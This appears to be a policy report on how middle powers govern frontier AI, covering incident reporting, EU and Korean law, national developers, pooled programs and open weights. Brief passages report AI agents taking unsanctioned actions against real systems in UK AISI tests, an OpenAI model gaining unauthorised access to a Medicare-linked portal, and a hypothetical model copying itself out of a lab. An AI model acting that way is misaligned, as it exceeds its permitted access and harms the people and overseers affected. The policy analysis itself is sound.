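The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting program, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend them. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names before it shares anything, and the FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports, and several other countries have set up similar ones.

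India's proposed database resembles this arrangement, while the EU's fines resemble the duty to report crashes. Aviation law requires reports of crashes, which are hard to hide, but the system protects people who report near misses because those are easy to hide. A government could do the same for AI by fining developers that conceal serious harm and promising not to punish those that promptly report a near miss. The promise would be less credible from a ministry that also funds the developer's competitors, which is a reason to have a separate body handle these reports, as the FAA did.

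Cybersecurity reporting rules offer a way to deal with leaks. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer has 24 hours to report a flaw in its product that attackers are exploiting. The report goes through a single platform to a national response team and the EU's cyber agency. The national team normally passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, but it can delay this if spreading the details would be dangerous. The 27 countries in this system have common courts and decades of practice in enforcing joint rules, which the United States, China and South Korea do not share.

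### The OECD and the Network

The OECD has come closest to creating an international hub for AI incidents. Its monitor collects incidents from news reports, so it needs no government's consent, but it misses incidents the press doesn't cover. It could not have picked up the false police tip before October. In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework with 29 items, seven of them mandatory, for national authorities to use in their own systems. If India and the EU both collected those seven, someone could combine their reports even though their laws differ.

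The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Schwab and colleagues. Some of the increase may come from journalists paying more attention.

The Network has not set up a public system for exchanging incident reports, but its members can still discover incidents. Schwab and colleagues report that UK AISI, while testing Mythos 5, recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs. The institute published an account, so other governments could learn from problems that a British government body had found in an American company's model. A capable institute in one more country can add information that no reporting duty would have produced, because its staff observe incidents directly.

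To use the Network as a private channel as well, its members would have to trust ten governments with details of unrepaired flaws, and their warnings would still not reach China through it. Mengesha's proposal requires less trust. Companies, cloud providers and government agencies would tell a public authority in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory, and the authority would look for gaps and incompatible plans. To discourage empty promises, companies could put up money that they would lose if they failed to act. The proposal is for a national registry, but governments could exchange their own plans in the same way, since plans for hypothetical accidents reveal much less than reports of real ones.

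## Does having its own developer make a government a better or worse partner on safety?

A government that funds an AI developer may hear about its failures early, but it also has a reason to keep them quiet. The same conflict of interest could lead it to weaken rules that the developer would find expensive, delay enforcing them, exempt military uses because its armed forces are a customer, or favour open release because publishing weights attracts users. But the country might also gain engineers who can test models, something to offer in negotiations and a stake in common rules.

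### France and Germany in the EU negotiations

In November 2023, EU negotiators were close to agreeing on binding duties for developers of the largest models when France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would publish a standard description of each model and follow a code of conduct, with no fines at first for breaking it. France had a promising new developer, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, which announced a funding round of about $500 million that month. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, campaigned against strict rules.

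The timing suggests that France and Germany were protecting their companies. But Italy signed the same paper without a comparable developer to protect, and the three governments did not get what they wanted. Blocking a law in the EU's Council takes at least four countries, however large they are, and the European Parliament insisted on binding duties. The December 2023 agreement included those duties, and France and Germany approved it two months later.

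The final text still suited Mistral. Developers that publish their weights under an open licence are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model carries systemic risk, and no model Mistral had released by then came near the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. France may have changed the law slightly in Mistral's favour, but it needed the support of too many others to change it much.

The EU has since postponed the law's main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. France and Germany had asked for a delay, but so had Sweden's prime minister, whose country has no developer like Mistral. In 2024, Germany's Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the largest models, but the German government kept asking for lighter rules, as did big companies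 such as Siemens and SAP.

The delay also did little for Mistral, because it covered uses of AI and not general-purpose models. The Commission's power to fine developers of those models took effect in August 2026 (이 and 남, 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수*). The Omnibus did weaken one rule for developers. According to Schwab and colleagues, it removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity, so the detailed safety code binds only the companies that sign it. Mistral signed in July 2025, a week after its chief executive joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year pause.

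### South Korea as promoter and regulator

South Korea's science ministry chooses the winners of the national AI contest, lends them chips, writes the safety rules and receives developers' safety reports. The country's AI law, the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of a Trust Foundation, also combines support for the industry with safety regulation. Under amendments in force since 21 July 2026, public bodies are also to consider AI products first when making purchases, the Korean newspaper Edaily reports.

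The penalties are tiny compared with the support. The largest fine is 30 million won, while each team's chips cost about 40 billion won for six months, so the fine would pay for a little over three hours of computing time. The ministry has also promised at least a year without fines. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, praised this approach, but AWS sells AI services and has an obvious reason to prefer guidance to punishment.

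South Korea's safety duties start at 10^26 FLOP, which no Korean model has reached. If the government only wanted to help domestic companies, it could set large fines for violating those duties and let American developers pay them. Its small fines make more sense as an attempt to attract investment and avoid a trade dispute with Washington than as protection for Korean developers. A country without its own developer could have the same motives.

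People also move between the developers and the government. Ha Jung-woo, who became vice chairman of the president's AI strategy council in August 2026, once ran an AI research centre at Naver Cloud, a company the ministry dropped from the contest in January. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks, vows push* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha wants South Korea to keep the ability to build frontier models because American export controls could return at any time. Ha also questioned whether the national program was still viable. Someone who has built large models can judge that better than most ministers, but may find it hard to regulate former colleagues.

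Defence exemptions are common, so they are only weak evidence that having its own developer makes a government more lenient. South Korea's law does not apply to AI used only for national defence or security, and a presidential decree defines which AI is exempt. The EU has a similar exemption, as does the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which five Latin American countries helped negotiate.

### Countries with and without programs

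The study of twenty middle powers by Schwab and colleagues records which of them have any binding provision of their own on general-purpose AI, which allows a rough comparison. France and Germany appear in the right-hand column below because their binding rules come from the EU, which the study counts separately.

| | Has a binding provision of its own | Has none |
|---|---|---|
| With a national model program | South Korea, India, Canada, UAE (one free zone in Dubai), EU | Japan, France, Switzerland |
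| Without one | UK, Brazil, Australia, Taiwan, Singapore, Peru | Germany, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Chile, South Africa |

Five of the eight governments with programs have binding provisions, as do six of the twelve without. This gap could easily be due to chance, since a random pick of eight from the twenty would include five or more with binding provisions nearly half the time. Counting Germany's announced plan as a program changes the shares to 56 and 55 per cent. Singapore and Taiwan have also paid for small language models of their own, and counting those as programs would change the result again.

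Many of these provisions have little to do with frontier safety. Brazil's, for example, cover crime, elections and the courts. Only the EU and South Korea have binding duties in force for the companies that build general-purpose models, and both have programs. The case against national developers would lead us to expect the opposite, but this could easily be chance, since two picked at random from the twenty would both have programs about one time in seven.

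The programs also could not have produced the laws, because the EU agreed on its AI Act before it funded OpenEuroLLM, and South Korea enacted its law months before it chose its teams. Existing companies could still have influenced both laws. Naver and LG, for example, were training models long before South Korea's contest.

Kenya and Nigeria have no frontier programs, but their draft bills contain some of the most demanding duties in the study. Both bills, neither of which is law, would make developers assess their models' risks and would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Kenya's would also create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. Politicians can easily propose strict duties when no local company has to comply with them, but a regulator in Nairobi would struggle to collect a fine from a company in San Francisco.

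A country without a national developer can still struggle to pass a strict law. Chile's bill has been before its legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they expected it to go no further in its present form. One said that academics, businesses and civil society groups had all opposed the government's revised text at public hearings.

Australia, which has no large national developer, has gone further than any of these in recent months. On 10 November 2026 its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a regulator and binding standards for every frontier AI company operating there. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties.

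But Australia also had a reason to act that most countries lack. In June, an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government ordered a review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches. In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White describes the whole plan as a response to that incident. A government with its own developer might have reacted the same way.

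Twenty countries are too few to separate the effect of having a developer from the effects of their other differences. Rich countries are more likely to have AI companies, but they also have stronger regulators and more trade to lose in a dispute with the United States. Governments also copy one another's laws, so the twenty cases are not independent. Schwab and colleagues say that countries with stronger AI industries may regulate less, but that their data cannot settle the question.

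Following one country as its program grows would be more informative. Japan is a good candidate because it has no binding law on general-purpose AI and is about to have a much bigger developer. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Even if these were no faster than the older B200s, and ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, one training run could pass California's threshold in under seven weeks:

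10^26 ÷ (27,500 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 4 × 10^6 seconds, or about 47 days

If Japan then introduced weaker rules than its ministries had planned, that would be better evidence that governments protect their own developers than any comparison between Japan and Kenya.

### What a developer adds to testing and negotiation

Engineers who have trained a large model should be better at testing one because they know, for example, how a team might tune a model to a benchmark. But South Korea, Japan, France and Canada would have government testers even without their national model programs. South Korea's safety institute is part of a state electronics research centre, and Japan's belongs to an agency that already worked on computer security. France's institute coordinates existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency. In Canada, one body runs academic research and another does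 government-directed work.

All four have done useful work in the Network's joint exercises, but Britain and Singapore, which led every exercise, have no program on South Korea's scale. Australia's Attorney-General's Department says that the country's safety institute has begun testing frontier systems. Testers need skilled people, computing power and access to models, all of which a government can arrange without paying for a national developer. (Britain also has Google DeepMind in London, which gives it an unusual number of people to hire from.)

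A national developer can still help by giving testers a model to practise on, as Mistral did for one of the Network's exercises. But if that model trails the frontier, testers learn little from it about dangers that appear only in the most advanced models.

A trailing developer also gives its government little to trade. The government could offer the United States early access to the developer's next model in return for early access to an American one, but American officials would learn little from the exchange. Commercial interests may be more useful for coordination. Mistral and Cohere sell abroad, so common testing rules would save them from preparing different documents for each country. Their governments therefore have some reason to support common rules, as long as the rules do not cost the companies more than they save.

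A national developer could also be a fallback if the United States or China left an agreement, because the remaining governments would still have models to study and people who understood them. But when the United States did not take part in the Network's July 2025 exercise, the other nine members carried on because they had testers, and national models played little part. A fallback model can keep a hospital running after access to foreign models is cut off, but having one does not let a government make an American company accept an inspection.

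### Leicht's objection and the replies

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers cannot steer the development of frontier models, so safety advocates are wasting their efforts trying to get them to. On this view, the EU could once use access to its market to change how foreign companies behaved because few politicians were paying attention. Officials settled the details, companies built systems to comply, and the rules were hard to undo by the time anyone objected. Leicht thinks this worked for data protection but won't work for AI, which every government now considers important. A developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the US administration for help, and European governments have good reason to fear retaliation.

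Leicht accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's code suits its purpose well, but doubts that the information it produces adds enough to California's law to justify the effort. Leicht also criticises advocates who have hesitated to support European data centres and frontier models, arguing that it would be reasonable to oppose these projects as a bad investment, but not because they might add another party to the race.

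Leicht wants middle powers to prepare for the effects of frontier models. Criminals may target their citizens first, because these countries are rich and may be slow to build defences. American companies may take over work local people used to do, leaving a government with less tax revenue just as more people need support. A country that cannot regulate the models can still invest in defences against cyberattacks and other misuse. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht adds that neglected middle powers could become dangerous by accepting ruinous terms for Chinese AI infrastructure or using their place in the chip supply chain to slow everyone down.

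One reply is that most of these governments already do much of what Leicht recommends. Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of the governments' rules deal with how people use AI, for example through public purchasing, financial supervision and online platforms. Their testing bodies have more technical ability than legal power, but a parliament can expand that power without asking the US government. This could let a regulator keep an unsafe model out of public hospitals, though it would not force an American company to redesign the model.

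Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals offering about $10 million, gives a more ambitious reply. It suggests that middle powers could act as independent evaluators, verify agreements as neutral parties, supply the chip industry and host data centres. As evidence that they already have influence, it cites the EU's binding rules, Britain's creation of the first AI safety institute and a research agenda that Singapore persuaded American and Chinese scientists to work on together. Leicht is one of its advisers, so the two sides may disagree less than their titles suggest.

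None of these roles requires a national model. An evaluator benefits from having staff who have trained models, but it can hire them. South Korea's memory factories and Japan's chip materials would matter to American companies even if neither country had trained a language model.

Having a domestic developer could be a disadvantage for a country that wants to act as a verifier. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit training and asked a third country to inspect their data centres. OpenAI would not want to show its methods to inspectors whose government was also funding a competitor. Singapore or Switzerland would probably look less threatening than France, though Switzerland would have to keep the inspectors well away from its own model builders. Ireland had a similar advantage when it campaigned for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it had no nuclear program of its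 own.

Leicht's doubts about enforcement also apply to evaluators, who depend on developers for access, and to verifiers, who need an agreement to verify. The EU can now fine American developers, which is more than Leicht's argument might lead one to expect, but this power won't be seriously tested until the EU tries to impose a large fine and the US government objects.

### One shared program or many separate ones

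Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and other middle powers pool major training runs, computing power, energy investment and testing, which are too expensive to do alone. Each country would keep control of its own applications. Together they would concentrate on robots and industrial AI for places such as power grids and hospitals, where buyers may refuse Chinese equipment at any price, and would not try to match the United States or China in every area.

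Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, suggest an "Airbus for AI", named after the aircraft maker that European governments created together. A joint public-private laboratory would train a family of general models and publish them for everyone to build on. Companies such as Mistral could then shift up to 70 per cent of their initial training budgets to specialised versions and products. Belfield favours a US-led partnership between governments and companies, which would keep US allies close to the frontier but leave them dependent on Washington.

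| | Separate programs | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Less for each country, but teams repeat the same work | Leicht estimates $500 billion for a frontier attempt; Brookings expects several hundred billion for its industrial plan |
| Developers | Many, all behind the frontier | Fewer, but one might reach the frontier |
| Safety rules | Each government writes its own | One set of tests, written by governments that also own the model |
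| Security of the weights | Many less valuable models to guard | One very valuable model to guard |
| Decision to release | The developer or its government | All the members, under whatever voting rule they choose |

If countries pool their chips, fewer developers have to make safety decisions, but the shared model can be much more capable and therefore more dangerous. The chips that South Korea lends one team could perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in six months. If ten countries each lent one team that many chips, every team would stay far below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. If one team could use all of those chips efficiently for a single run, it would reach 1.4 × 10^26.

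A shared program would make common safety rules easier to establish because the members would have to agree on how to test their own model. They could then ask other developers to pass the same tests. But every member would have a stake in the model passing, including countries that had been fairly neutral before, so the evaluators would need a separate budget and the right to publish bad results without the developer's permission.

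Weights are usually easier to protect in one well-guarded place than in ten, but that advantage disappears if each government insists on a copy. A shared laboratory would also employ people from many countries, and its model would be more valuable to steal than any national model today. Taylor and Tan avoid theft by publishing the weights, but then nobody can withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

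The voting rule could matter as much as the security. Requiring unanimity to release a model would let one cautious government hold it back, while requiring unanimity to halt the project would let one ambitious government keep it going. A safety-minded founder would want unanimity for releases, but a finance minister who had just spent several billion euros on the project might not want a rule that makes release harder.

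EU countries would find it hard to agree on any of this, since they already compete over where data centres go and whose company leads. Brookings reports that the public money for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" has shrunk to at most €10 billion. A quick increase is unlikely because changing the EU's long-term budget requires unanimity.

The United States might also object. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters obtained in August 2026, warning Pax Silica countries against joining "duplicative" initiatives whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target seems to be China's WAICO, but officials could apply the same wording to a shared European and Asian program. It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter.

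### Publishing the weights

Mistral, the Swiss universities and the Korean contestants have released open-weight models. Open release suits a developer that trails the frontier, because people who would not pay for its model may still download it, and other people's improvements make it more useful. A government that wants its developer to succeed may therefore oppose limits on open release.

The safety objection to open-weight models is that people can cheaply remove their safeguards and developers cannot recall the copies. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) accepts this but argues that restricting the models may only move the risk elsewhere, because people who lose legal access may use smuggled chips, unofficial copies or foreign suppliers that nobody supervises. Countries with little computing power would also become more dependent on foreign cloud companies. Gomes cites a finding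 that only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the processors needed for AI, and that the United States and China together had almost as many of these centres as all other countries combined.

Gomes also points out that users can weaken a closed model's safeguards if its developer lets them fine-tune it. That is a fair reason not to treat closed models as safe, but a company can cut off a customer it catches doing this, which it can't do once the weights are on someone else's computer.

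Gomes would keep the models open and put some of the controls into hardware, with chips that can prove what they are running. Chips already in use would remain outside this system for years, and governments would have to prevent the system from being used to watch ordinary users. It might make future releases safer, but it offers little protection against models that people can already run on an old machine.

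The danger a national release adds depends on what people can already download. Apertus gives criminals almost nothing they can't get from better Chinese models, and it gives Swiss hospitals a model that no foreign government can switch off. A national model would add more danger if its developer gave it a dangerous skill, such as designing proteins, or if it were unusually good at writing scams in a language that other models handle badly. An average benchmark score could miss either problem, so testers should check for both before release.

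The case for open release is much weaker for a shared laboratory near the frontier. Its model could be the first downloadable one with some dangerous ability, and publishing it would help attackers as well as the countries that paid for it. Members could reduce their dependence on the United States by running private copies in a few secure data centres, and publish the weights once comparable models were already available and testers had studied the risks. That would disappoint countries outside the group, which would have to keep relying on American companies or downloaded Chinese models until then.
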